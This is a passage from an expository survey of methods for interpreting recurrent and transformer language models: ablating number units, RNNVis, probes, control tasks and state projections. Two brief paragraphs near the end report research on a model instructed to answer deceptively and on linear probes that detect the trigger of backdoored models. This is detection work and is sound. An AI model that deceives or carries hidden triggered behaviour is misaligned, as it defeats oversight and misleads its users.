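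They gave the network the beginning of a sentence and counted its prediction as correct if the right form of the verb was more probable than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of structure and number. They then zeroed each of the 1,300 units, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 damaged accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 only for singular ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10 per cent.

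| Beginning of the sentence | All units | Without 776 (plural) | Without 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

Removing the units has the most effect when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb, where accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. When the verb directly follows the subject, the network still performs well without them. The artificial sentences were important for finding both units because, on a test set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit made no comparable difference.

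Lakretz and colleagues then drew the gates and the cell value of both units as line graphs. Each graph has four lines, one for each combination of a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural second noun, averaged over sentences of that kind. They compared the lines with those of an ideal memory for grammatical number. In this ideal, the input gate opens at the subject, then closes and stays shut so that the second noun cannot overwrite the cell. The forget gate clears the cell at the subject and then stays at 1. The cell value remains steady until the output gate opens just before the verb.

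The real lines were close to the ideal ones. The main difference was that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this may help with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

LSTMVis would probably have missed these units because it selects only units whose values are above a threshold, and both of these mark their number with negative cell values. A threshold low enough to include a strongly negative cell would also include most of the other cells.

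### Units that follow the last noun or the syntax

Without unit 776, the network still predicted the verb after "the boys", so it had to store number elsewhere too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to decode the subject's number from all the other units when the network processed the subject. The probe kept working for the next few words. At a second noun with the opposite number, its answers almost exactly reversed, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

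They identified ten such units. Removing them lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did. The network therefore stores grammatical number in two ways, and only the two long-range units retain it when another noun intervenes.

The line graphs show when the gates of these two units open and close, but not what controls them. To find out, Lakretz and colleagues trained a model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases were still open at each word, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, had an unusually clear line, which stayed high from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them, and then fell sharply.

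Unit 1150 also had unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates were 7 and 16 standard deviations below. When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units towards keeping their stored values and blocking new input. These weights are part of the network, so they are better evidence of a link between the units than similar lines on a graph.

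However, Lakretz and colleagues also ablated unit 1150 on its own, and only ablating either of the two number units consistently reduced accuracy to chance on the hard sentences. Unit 1150 is therefore very unlikely to be the only thing that controls the number units' gates. When they removed all the syntax units together, accuracy fell on sentences with a second noun, although the result was only marginally significant for one of the four artificial conditions.

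### Twenty more networks and a prediction

This arrangement might have arisen by chance in a single network. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the work in Italian with 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much removing each one harmed performance, then removed the highest-ranked units together. When the subject was plural and the second noun singular, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and removing three was enough for every network. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same pattern of gates and cell values as in English. Seven of these networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other.

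Removing still more units took accuracy below chance, which means that the networks usually predicted a singular verb. Networks evidently default to the singular when their number units are set to zero, and this accounts for part of the drop in accuracy for plural subjects.

The line graphs also led to a prediction about sentences that the researchers had not tested. If one or two units hold the subject's number until its verb appears, they cannot hold another number in the meantime. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number of "boy" occupies them until "knows". The network should therefore lose the number of "farmer" before it reaches "watches".

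As predicted, the Italian network failed on inner verbs of this kind, making systematic errors that brought it below chance. Italian speakers also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, but stayed above chance. The prediction could easily have been wrong, so its success is more convincing than more graphs of the same units would have been.

### Units in newer models

Agreement depends on few units in some transformers too. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about grammatical number in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They tested components by removing them and by replacing their values with those from the same sentence in the other number. If the predicted verb changes to match after a replacement, the component carries the number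 itself and isn't merely needed for the network to work.

They repeated the tests at several points in training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of its training and stayed good at it, but early on it relied on two different attention heads and on more neurons. Lakretz and colleagues had wanted to know when their number units appeared during training, but left that for later work.

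Some recent work on recurrent networks still labels units from pictures alone. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026) describes an LSTM with 64 units that predicts the stress in a material as it deforms. In a heatmap averaged over the test set, some units stayed active throughout, while others reacted when the direction of loading changed. The study suggests that the first group are "memory" neurons and the second are "event" neurons. It did not remove either group to see whether the predictions lost track of the material's history.

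Researchers have combined selection by threshold with ablation in Mamba. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. For each channel, they multiplied the fractions of the old state kept at each step to find how much of the earliest content remained at the end. They called a channel long-term if more than 70 per cent of its state coordinates kept at least 70 per cent of that content.

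Disrupting these channels in the three layers that had the most of them sharply reduced recall of the first statement, while disrupting the same number of random channels made little difference. This comparison is lenient because many random channels would not have retained information about the first statement anyway.

More than one set of units can pass the same ablation test. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, in which groups of channels called heads share a gate. They selected the heads whose gates opened specifically at the start of a text. Suppressing the output of these heads made the next few predictions much worse. In a separate test, the model could normally retrieve 30 out of 30 facts from a long text, but it retrieved none with these heads suppressed. Suppressing another set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, harmed the predictions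 at least as much. The ablations by Lakretz and colleagues are less open to this objection because they tested every unit individually, though not every group of units.

Jiang and Zhang also changed the gate values they had used to select the heads. This changed the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of error, whereas suppressing the output of the same heads changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads' effect on prediction therefore came mostly from something other than the gate activity used to select them.

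## Linking units and states to words

With LSTMVis, users have to work out what a unit represents by reading the passages in which it is active. Two other designs display the relevant words directly. RNNVis labels units with the words that change them most, and predictive semantic encodings show which output words a vector predicts.

### The expected response to a word

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which Yao Ming and colleagues introduce RNNVis, starts from the change in the hidden state at each time step. The state begins at zero, so the final state is the sum of these changes. A classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the final state's units, so the score also splits into one part for each word. The change at a word is therefore a natural measure of its effect.

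The same word can change the state differently in different sentences, so Ming and colleagues average over every occurrence:

```
r_t  = h_t − h_{t-1}                              response at time step t
s(w) = average of r_t over all steps with word w   expected response to w
```

Suppose "for" occurs three times in a text, and the value of unit 1 goes from 0.1 to 0.5, from −0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.3 to 0.5. The changes are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so the unit's expected response to "for" is their average, 0.4. To explain a unit, RNNVis lists the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative. For an LSTM, it normally uses changes in the cell state instead of the hidden state.

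### Groups of units and word clouds

Ming and colleagues treat the expected responses as a graph. Each unit and each word is a point, and the line between a unit and a word carries the unit's expected response to that word. An invented example with three units and four words looks like this:

| | for | with | would | could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
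| Unit 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Co-clustering sorts units and words together into groups, so that strong lines mostly run within a group and weak ones between groups. In this example, it should put units 1 and 2 with the prepositions and unit 3 with "would" and "could". RNNVis uses spectral co-clustering, which calculates coordinates for units and words from the whole table and then groups points that lie close together. The user chooses the number of groups.

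RNNVis draws each group of units as a block of small squares, called a memory chip, and each group of words as a word cloud. A band joins a chip to a cloud, and its width shows the average expected response between them. In the example, this average is 0.45 for the prepositions and their two units, and 0.6 for the other pair. The averages for the two cross-group links are 0.025 and 0.05. In their first case study, Ming and colleagues hid all links weaker than 20 per cent of the strongest. In the example, this rule would remove both cross-group links.

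Averaging can also hide a strong link when units respond to the same words with opposite signs. If unit 2 responded to the prepositions with −0.5 and −0.3, it would carry as much information about them as before. But if the algorithm kept it beside unit 1, the average would fall from 0.45 to 0.05 and the band would disappear. If the algorithm separated the two units, the picture would show two groups for one kind of information. One of Ming and colleagues' LSTMs contained such a pair, units 48 and 123, which responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell" with opposite signs.

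A more basic limitation is that an expected response describes what changes a unit, which can differ from what the unit stores. In the two-unit bracket counter, the string "( a ( b ) )" gives these expected responses:

| | Opening bracket | Letter | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Unit 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Both units store the depth, mixed with the letter mark, but RNNVis would describe unit 1 mainly by the closing bracket and unit 2 mainly by the opening bracket. Unit 1 responds weakly to opening brackets because the second one in the string adds 1 but also erases the 1 left by the preceding letter. So a unit's response to a word includes the fading of what the previous word left behind.

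### What people found with RNNVis

In the first case study, one of the co-authors, a deep-learning researcher, used the tool on networks that predict the next word in the Penn Treebank. He began with an LSTM that had two layers of 200 units and asked for ten groups. One cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained modal verbs. A third mixed adjectives, determiners and possessive pronouns, which Ming and colleagues argue belong together because they all specify a following noun.

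The network had received no grammatical labels, so it had evidently learned some grammar from prediction alone. Ming and colleagues attribute the similar responses to the way the network updates its state, not just to similarities between the words' input vectors. They could have tested this by clustering the input vectors and checking whether the same clouds appeared.

The researcher then compared a simple recurrent network with an LSTM, each with two layers of 600 units. The simple network's responses were larger and more variable. Ming and colleagues plausibly suggest that the LSTM's "lazy" updating helps it remember for longer. However, they measured the LSTM's cell state and the simple network's hidden state. Only the hidden state has to stay between −1 and 1, so the sizes of their responses are not strictly comparable.

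They also found that the GRU's responses resembled the LSTM's in shape and range, and suggested this might explain why the two kinds of network perform similarly. In their own experiment, however, the GRU had a test perplexity of 116.4, much closer to the simple network's 119.9 than to the 93.5 of the LSTM of the same size.

In the second, more practical case study, Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units on 20,000 Yelp reviews to separate positive from negative ones, and it classified 88.6 per cent of the test reviews correctly. With two groups, RNNVis produced a cloud of positive words and a cloud of negative ones. The negative cloud lacked "bad" and "worst", although both words occurred in the reviews. This made the expert suspicious, and positive reviews proved to outnumber negative ones by about three to one, an imbalance that counting the labels would have revealed sooner. When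 the network was retrained on data balanced by over-sampling, its accuracy rose to 91.9 per cent and the missing words appeared.

This case study also shows that the response to a word can depend on its context, which an average over all its occurrences would hide. The expert compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in the opposite order. At "though", the group of units associated with negative words changed much more in the first sentence, where the word follows praise. RNNVis therefore also draws the spread of the responses to a word. For individual sentences, it draws a bar chart at each word that shows how much each group of units has gained and lost.

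Four people with experience in machine learning then tried the tool, after an introduction and a presentation of the first case study. Ming and colleagues showed them the two Yelp networks and asked which performed better. All four chose correctly, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. They found the tool usable, though one at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network. Two wanted it to support other displays, such as training error curves, and another wanted to see the network's predictions beside the sentence.

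RNNVis needs a vocabulary because it averages over repeated occurrences of the same word, whereas an exact measurement such as a wind speed may never recur. In *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to networks that forecast air pollution in Hong Kong. They divided each input feature into low, middle and high values at its 25th and 75th percentiles, and compared a unit's activations in each range with its activations overall. They measured the strength of the link with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and set it to zero if the gap was not statistically significant. They clustered units and features separately, because co-clustering forced each group of units to pair with one group of features and produced poorer groups.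 In one network, two sizes of airborne particle, PM2.5 and PM10, always fell into the same group. The two usually rise and fall together, so a unit that responds to only one of them would appear to respond to both.

### Predictive semantic encodings

RNNVis links units to the words a network reads, while *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* links whole vectors to the words the network might predict. Sawatzky and colleagues trained the LSTM first and then fitted 17 linear classifiers, one for each kind of vector, so the classifiers did not influence it. Each classifier gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

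To colour the rectangle beside each bar chart, the tool takes the most likely tenth of the vocabulary, about 1,500 words, and adds up the probabilities for each part of speech. The part of speech with the largest total sets the colour, such as purple for verbs or green for nouns. The smaller that total is, the more white the tool mixes in. If verbs have 90 per cent of the probability, the rectangle is a strong purple, and if three parts of speech have a third each, it is pale. The purple is equally strong whether the probability falls on one verb or is spread over five hundred, so it doesn't show whether the classifier predicts a particular verb.

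This method shows a gate, a cell state and the final prediction in the same form, so a reader can compare them without knowing anything about their units. But the prediction beside a gate comes from the added classifier, not from the LSTM, which never predicts a word from that gate alone. Each classifier has about 4.4 million weights, one for every pair of unit and word, so it can learn a good deal about English by itself. One of the 17 vectors is the input vector for the current word. A classifier trained on it can learn which words tend to follow which, and produce sensible bar charts without any information about the earlier words. A fair test of any other vector is how much better its classifier predicts than this one.

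Sawatzky and colleagues tested the classifiers by their perplexity on held-out text. If p_t is the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next at step t, then over T steps

```
perplexity = (1/p_1 × 1/p_2 × ... × 1/p_T)^(1/T)
```

For two words with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, the perplexity is the square root of 10 × 1,000, or 100. The classifier for the LSTM's final output scored almost as well as the LSTM itself, but the classifiers for the second layer's cell state, and for the part of that state that remains after the forget gate, did far worse.

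Sawatzky and colleagues regard this as informative, not a fault, because they expect the cell state's encoding to be ambiguous until the output gate has selected from it. In their example sentence, the cell state's rectangles are nearly white at two steps, with the top three words equally likely.

But these two classifiers evidently did worse than uniform guessing, which ambiguity alone cannot explain, so they must have been confidently wrong at least some of the time. A few such errors are enough, because perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, and one tiny probability can raise it enormously. If nine words out of ten receive a probability of 1/100 and the tenth receives 10^−40, the perplexity is about 630,000. The colours could therefore be reasonable at most steps and badly wrong at a few, and the scores for individual steps would show whether they are.

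Sawatzky and colleagues attribute the contrast between the cell state and the final output to the output gate, which they call the only difference between the two vectors. But in their equations, the LSTM also applies tanh to the cell state before the gate acts, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. The classifier for the cell state seems to receive the raw values, which have no limit, and a very large value can produce an extreme probability that greatly worsens perplexity. Training a new classifier on the cell state after tanh would separate the two explanations. A score close to those of the other vectors would mean the problem was mostly scale, while a score that stayed poor would mean the output gate was responsible.

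### Diagnostic classifiers

These classifiers are probes that predict the next word. A probe can also predict something that never appears in the network's output, such as an intermediate step of a calculation. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) call such probes diagnostic classifiers and argue, in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, that they still work on networks too large to understand from drawings.

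They trained networks to read sums spelled out in words, with brackets, and to give the answer. One way to do this is recursive: work out the value inside the current brackets and put the earlier results aside until they are needed. The other is cumulative: keep a running total, and keep track of whether the next number should be added or subtracted. For "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", the two strategies give different intermediate values:

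| After | five | two | three | seven | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: value in the current brackets | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Cumulative: running total | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activations of their best GRU, which had only 15 units. Two units changed sharply whenever the running total would switch from adding to subtracting, but one of them barely affected the answer. A third looked as if it might follow the scope of a minus sign. They could learn little more from the plots. Plots had been enough to interpret another network in the same study, which combined the numbers in the order set by the brackets, but its states had only two units.

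They then trained linear probes to predict the intermediate values from all 15 units at once. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and 0.52 with the recursive values. For sums of this length, another probe predicted with an accuracy of 0.93 whether the network should be adding or subtracting. The network therefore seems to use something close to the cumulative strategy.

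Comparing the two strategies provides stronger evidence than a single high score would. Both probes had the same form and received the same states, so the power of the probe alone cannot easily explain why one did so much better. However, the states did not fit the cumulative strategy perfectly. The probes for that strategy did poorly on sums whose brackets all open towards the right, although these should be no harder for someone keeping a running total. Their predictions also changed slightly at every word, whereas a true running total changes only at numbers.

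The argument about scale is convincing, because a probe can combine 600 units as easily as 15 and gives one score for thousands of sequences, too many to inspect by eye. But a probe tests only the hypotheses that researchers already have, and they can find new ones by looking at a picture. Hupkes and colleagues had also not yet tried their method on a large network with a realistic task.

*Under the Hood* probed a language model that had two layers of 650 units. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for the subject's number at each word position from a subject to its verb, and tested every probe at every other position. For sentences that the network handled correctly, the probes for the positions in between worked well at one another's positions, but the probes for the subject and the verb transferred poorly. So the network stores the subject's number in one form when it reads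 the noun and in another between the noun and the verb. This fits the separate short-range and long-range units that Lakretz and colleagues later found by ablation. It also means that a probe can fail at some position even though the information is there in a different form.

### Control tasks

A probe that scores well may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the state. Hupkes and colleagues already worried about this when they considered probing gates, because gates might need a non-linear probe, which could compute features that the network never used.

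*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a second task with meaningless answers to measure how much of a score comes from the probe. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in all contexts, so "run" might always count as an adverb. No language model would have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

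They tested this on ELMo, whose representations come from LSTMs that read text in both directions. The table gives accuracies in per cent for its first LSTM layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but less selective, at 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer's small lead may have come from words being easier to identify there.

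Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but not this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. This measures how much effort the probe needs to predict the labels as well as how accurate it is. Their measure was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not.

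*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new kind of probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random labels, less than 20 points below its score for parts of speech. This small gap made the probe look like the least selective in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. This seems right, since a state that clearly identifies the current word makes any fixed labelling of words easier to learn, and identifying the word is part of what the network does.

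Researchers have nevertheless continued to use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for part-of-speech tagging using Hewitt and Liang's method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, listed control tasks first among its standards for probing, followed by the advice to use the simplest probe that will do.

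### Information the network does not use

Control tasks do not test whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. The state may contain information that even a linear probe can decode but that the network does not use, as with the letter mark in the bracket counter.

Only an intervention can settle this. Barez and colleagues credit *Under the Hood* with the first demonstration that a trained probe can steer a model. A later method, amnesic probing, uses the probe to decide what to remove. If w is the direction that a linear probe reads, the method replaces the state h by

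```
h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w
```

and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, −1), the formula gives (2, 2), which is the bracket counter's state at "b" without the letter mark. In a large network, unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the information is unused, because the same information may exist in a second place. A change is not conclusive either if the removal damaged something else along the way.

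By 2026, researchers broadly accepted the objection. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to show that information is present, compare layers and generate hypotheses, but not to support claims about which information a model uses. They also warn that a low probe score does not show that the information is absent.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can decode with what affects the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a transformer, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the direction of a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have produced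 fewer than one.

Removing features that appeared on both lists reversed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements with 16 features, and for up to 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent. The gap was narrower, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The features that best match a probe's direction therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but they are a poor guide to which features matter most, partly because a feature can match the direction closely but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took the features' activity into account, removing 16 features reversed 17.6 per cent of the answers.

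A signal inside a network can serve as an alarm for a behaviour even if the network does not use it, as long as the signal continues to accompany the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. A simple linear probe gave a triggered input a higher score than an ordinary one in over 99 per cent of comparisons.

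## Two-dimensional maps of state vectors

Researchers can look for groups, paths and gaps in a map of hidden states without choosing a property in advance, as they must with a probe. The projection largely determines which of these patterns they can trust. The two main projection methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE, preserve different distances.

### Principal component analysis

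PCA finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. If m is the average state, and v_1 and v_2 are these two directions, each of length 1, then the state h goes to the point

```
y = ( v_1 · (h − m),  v_2 · (h − m) )
```

Each coordinate is a weighted sum of units, like the output of a linear probe, but the weights are based on the variance of the states rather than on any property, so the direction of greatest variance need not represent a particular property. For the six states of the two-unit bracket counter, the first component, v_1, is about (0.91, 0.41) and accounts for 74 per cent of the variance. Depth lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the letter mark along (0.71, −0.71), so v_1 is mostly depth with some of the letter mark mixed in.

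Projecting states with PCA can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. Two points that are separated on a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full state space, but points that touch on the plot may also be far apart. In the bracket counter, the states at "a" and at the second opening bracket are 2 apart in the full space but only 0.82 apart along the first component.

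The share of variance in the two components shows how much the plot leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares six projections and reports that two components kept 49.1 per cent of the variance in preprocessed measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells. They kept only 6.6 per cent for 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The states of a recurrent language model are probably more like the Wikipedia vectors.

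### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It has no fixed directions. Instead, it turns distances between states into probabilities, does the same for distances on the map, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible:

```
p_j|i = exp(−|h_j − h_i|² / 2σ_i²) / (sum of the same term over all k ≠ i)
p_ij  = (p_j|i + p_i|j) / 2n
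q_ij  = 1 / (1 + |y_j − y_i|²) / (sum of the same term over all pairs)
cost  = sum over all pairs of p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)
```

The first line gives the strength with which state j counts as a neighbour of state i, which falls quickly with distance. The second averages the two directions, where n is the number of states. The third gives the equivalent strength for points on the map. t-SNE sets the width σ_i separately for each state so that every state has the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity. It is the same measure as for language models, applied to neighbours instead of words.

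A pair adds a lot to the loss if p_ij is large and q_ij is small, which happens when two close neighbours end up far apart on the map. A pair with a tiny p_ij adds almost nothing, so t-SNE does little to preserve long distances, and the gaps between clusters are unreliable. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because σ_i is larger where states are sparse and smaller where they are dense, which evens out the difference. The plot shows most reliably which points are close neighbours, though even that is approximate. In the comparison by de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE preserved local structure best on four datasets, while PCA and a method that tries to match all distances preserved global structure best.

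### One film review on the map

Garcia and colleagues used t-SNE to map the states of an LSTM with one layer of 100 units, which classified 85 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly. They ran the first 100 reviews through the network and plotted the state after each word on one map. They coloured each point by the network's prediction at that word, from pink for negative through grey to blue for positive. The points seem to form a continuous band from pink to blue.

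The smooth change of colour is partly a result of the method. The prediction depends on a weighted sum of the units, so nearly identical states have nearly identical colours, and t-SNE places such states side by side. The colours would blend locally even if the network classified reviews badly.

When the user selects a review, the tool fades the other points and joins the review's states with straight lines. The user can also set a threshold on a bar chart of the distances between successive states. The tool then labels the path with the words that moved the state further than the threshold.

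One review starts out on the positive side. When the network reaches the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, its prediction jumps to strongly positive, although nothing in the sentence so far suggests praise. Later the path crosses into the pink region, and the network correctly classifies the review as negative. Garcia and colleagues regard the jump as a sign of an undesired bias, since an actor's name should not affect the prediction. The map is useful for spotting such jumps, but one review is not enough to establish that the name caused this one, because the new state also depends on the earlier words. Replacing the name with others in the same sentence would be a simple test.

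The same review shows why the bar chart is necessary. The state moved further at the step drawn as a blue line at the top of the map than at the step drawn as a long pink line on the left. The lengths of the lines do not show this, but the bars do, because they measure distances between the full 100-unit states.

Another path helps to explain why the network classified a negative review as positive. The second half of the review named an actor and then described a different, better film. The review ended with the words "academy award winner", so no later text could change the prediction.

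### News topics and the class heatmap

A single scale from pink to blue works for only two classes. Garcia and colleagues also trained an LSTM on Reuters articles from the five most common topics: company earnings, acquisitions, foreign exchange, crude oil and grain. It classified 93 per cent of the test articles correctly. On the map of states from 500 articles, each point's colour shows only the most likely topic, so points look the same whether the predicted probability of that topic is 95 per cent or 25 per cent.

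The tool's heatmap of class predictions shows the difference, with stronger colours for higher confidence. It agrees with the map in two cases. For one article on earnings, the network did not favour any topic until about the fifteenth word, and its prediction hardly changed after the twentieth. Another article's path ran along the border between earnings and acquisitions on the map, and its heatmap showed similar confidence in both.

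The path of one article on foreign exchange lies well inside the foreign-exchange region of the map, which suggests a confident prediction, but the heatmap shows nearly equal confidence in all five topics. Recolouring the map by each article's true topic helps explain this disagreement. Many of the points at the top of the map, where the network predicts foreign exchange, belong to articles on crude oil or grain, which were rarer in the data. The region seems to hold many states that the network cannot classify well.

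Garcia and colleagues supported their tool with examples like these. They reported no user study or measure of how faithfully the map preserved the states, and they considered the choice of projection and settings beyond the scope of their paper. They used the first 100 reviews and the first 500 articles instead of random samples. Their code is public, so other researchers could check whether the band and the regions still appear with a different perplexity or different texts.

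### Loops in the state of an LSTM

Smith and colleagues used PCA and mapped cell states instead of hidden states. Their LSTM had two layers of 32 units, so each point summarises 64 cells. Its first task was to predict the next value of a square wave that repeats every 16 steps. The network received the true values for about the first 60 per cent of the test and its own predictions after that. Smith and colleagues calculated the two principal components from the first part only and projected the rest onto them, which standard t-SNE does not allow.

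After one period, the states settled into a loop, completing one lap per period of the wave. The switches from high to low were on one side of the loop and the switches from low to high on the other. The loop alone is weak evidence that the network represents the wave internally, because any state that synchronises with a repeating input will trace a closed path. But the states also stayed close to the same loop when the network received its own predictions as input. Smith and colleagues concluded that the network contains an internal representation of the wave and uses the input mainly to synchronise and correct small errors. However, its predictions were also a square wave, so the network was still receiving a periodic input. Holding the input constant would show whether the state keeps circling by itself.

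A second signal alternated between two periods of the square wave and two shorter periods of a triangle wave. The states followed a separate path for each wave. They also took slightly different routes through the first and second square periods, with matching switch points about 1 unit apart on a plot roughly 14 units wide. PCA cannot create a gap, so the states themselves must differ. The network needs some such difference because a triangle wave follows only the second square period.

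The third task was to predict hourly water use in student accommodation. Smith and colleagues trained this network on two-day stretches of data from several buildings and plotted its states over a week of readings from one meter. Nearby points tended to have similar predictions. On 1 November the network made an unusual prediction for 15:00, and its state had left the normal path two hours earlier. They suggest that one could have noticed this outlier in advance. However, they had smoothed the readings with a four-hour moving average, so a sudden change in water use would have appeared gradually in the input, which might have given the same warning. They also did not count how often the state left the path and no unusual prediction followed.

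When this network received its own predictions as input, it could not reproduce the daily pattern, and its state moved to the centre of the plot and stayed there. Smith and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on current input than on its memory. They did not report how much variance the two components kept for any of the three tasks, although PCA computes this figure automatically.

### Units as points

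In all these maps, each point is the whole state at one time step, so the map shows how the state moves. One can also plot the same numbers with one point per unit, to show which units behave alike. For the bracket counter, the map of states has six points with two coordinates each, and the map of units has two points with six coordinates each.

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) maps each unit at each time step in each epoch (a pass through the training data) as a separate point. Unlike the other maps, those made with this method, MM-PHATE, can show how a network develops during training. Each point is based on the unit's activations on a set of sample inputs, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

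MM-PHATE then builds a network of links between the points. It links different units if they belong to the same time step and epoch, and it links each unit to itself at other time steps and epochs. The more similar the activations, the stronger the link. All other pairs have no direct link. The method next imagines a walker who moves from point to point and prefers strong links. If P^t_i lists the probabilities of where a walker from point i will be after t moves, the distance between two points is

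```
distance(i, j) = | log P^t_i − log P^t_j |
```

Two points are therefore close if walkers that start from them tend to end up in the same places, even if the points have no direct link. Finally, MM-PHATE arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that distances on the map match this closeness as well as possible, a step taken from an earlier method called PHATE.

A later, rewritten version of the paper first tests MM-PHATE on ten artificial units with known behaviour. Four always settle to rest, while the other six change over the epochs from settling to oscillating. MM-PHATE placed the oscillations from different epochs on one shared loop, whereas PCA, t-SNE and UMAP (a close relative of t-SNE) mostly showed the oscillations growing. These results may differ partly because of how the data were prepared, since MM-PHATE's rescaling removes much of the difference in size between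 oscillations. If the other methods received unscaled activations, as their growing loops suggest, the comparison was not quite fair.

Xie and colleagues then trained a 20-unit LSTM for 200 epochs to identify which of eight directions a monkey was reaching in from recordings of its brain. Validation accuracy reached 74 per cent. The 20 units, 600 time steps and 200 epochs give 2.4 million possible points, so they plotted only a sample. They measured how widely the 20 units were spread on the map at each time step. Between epochs 30 and 50, as accuracy began to rise, the spread shrank at early time steps and grew at late ones. After about epoch 90, when the network was overfitting, the spread grew at early time steps and shrank at late ones.

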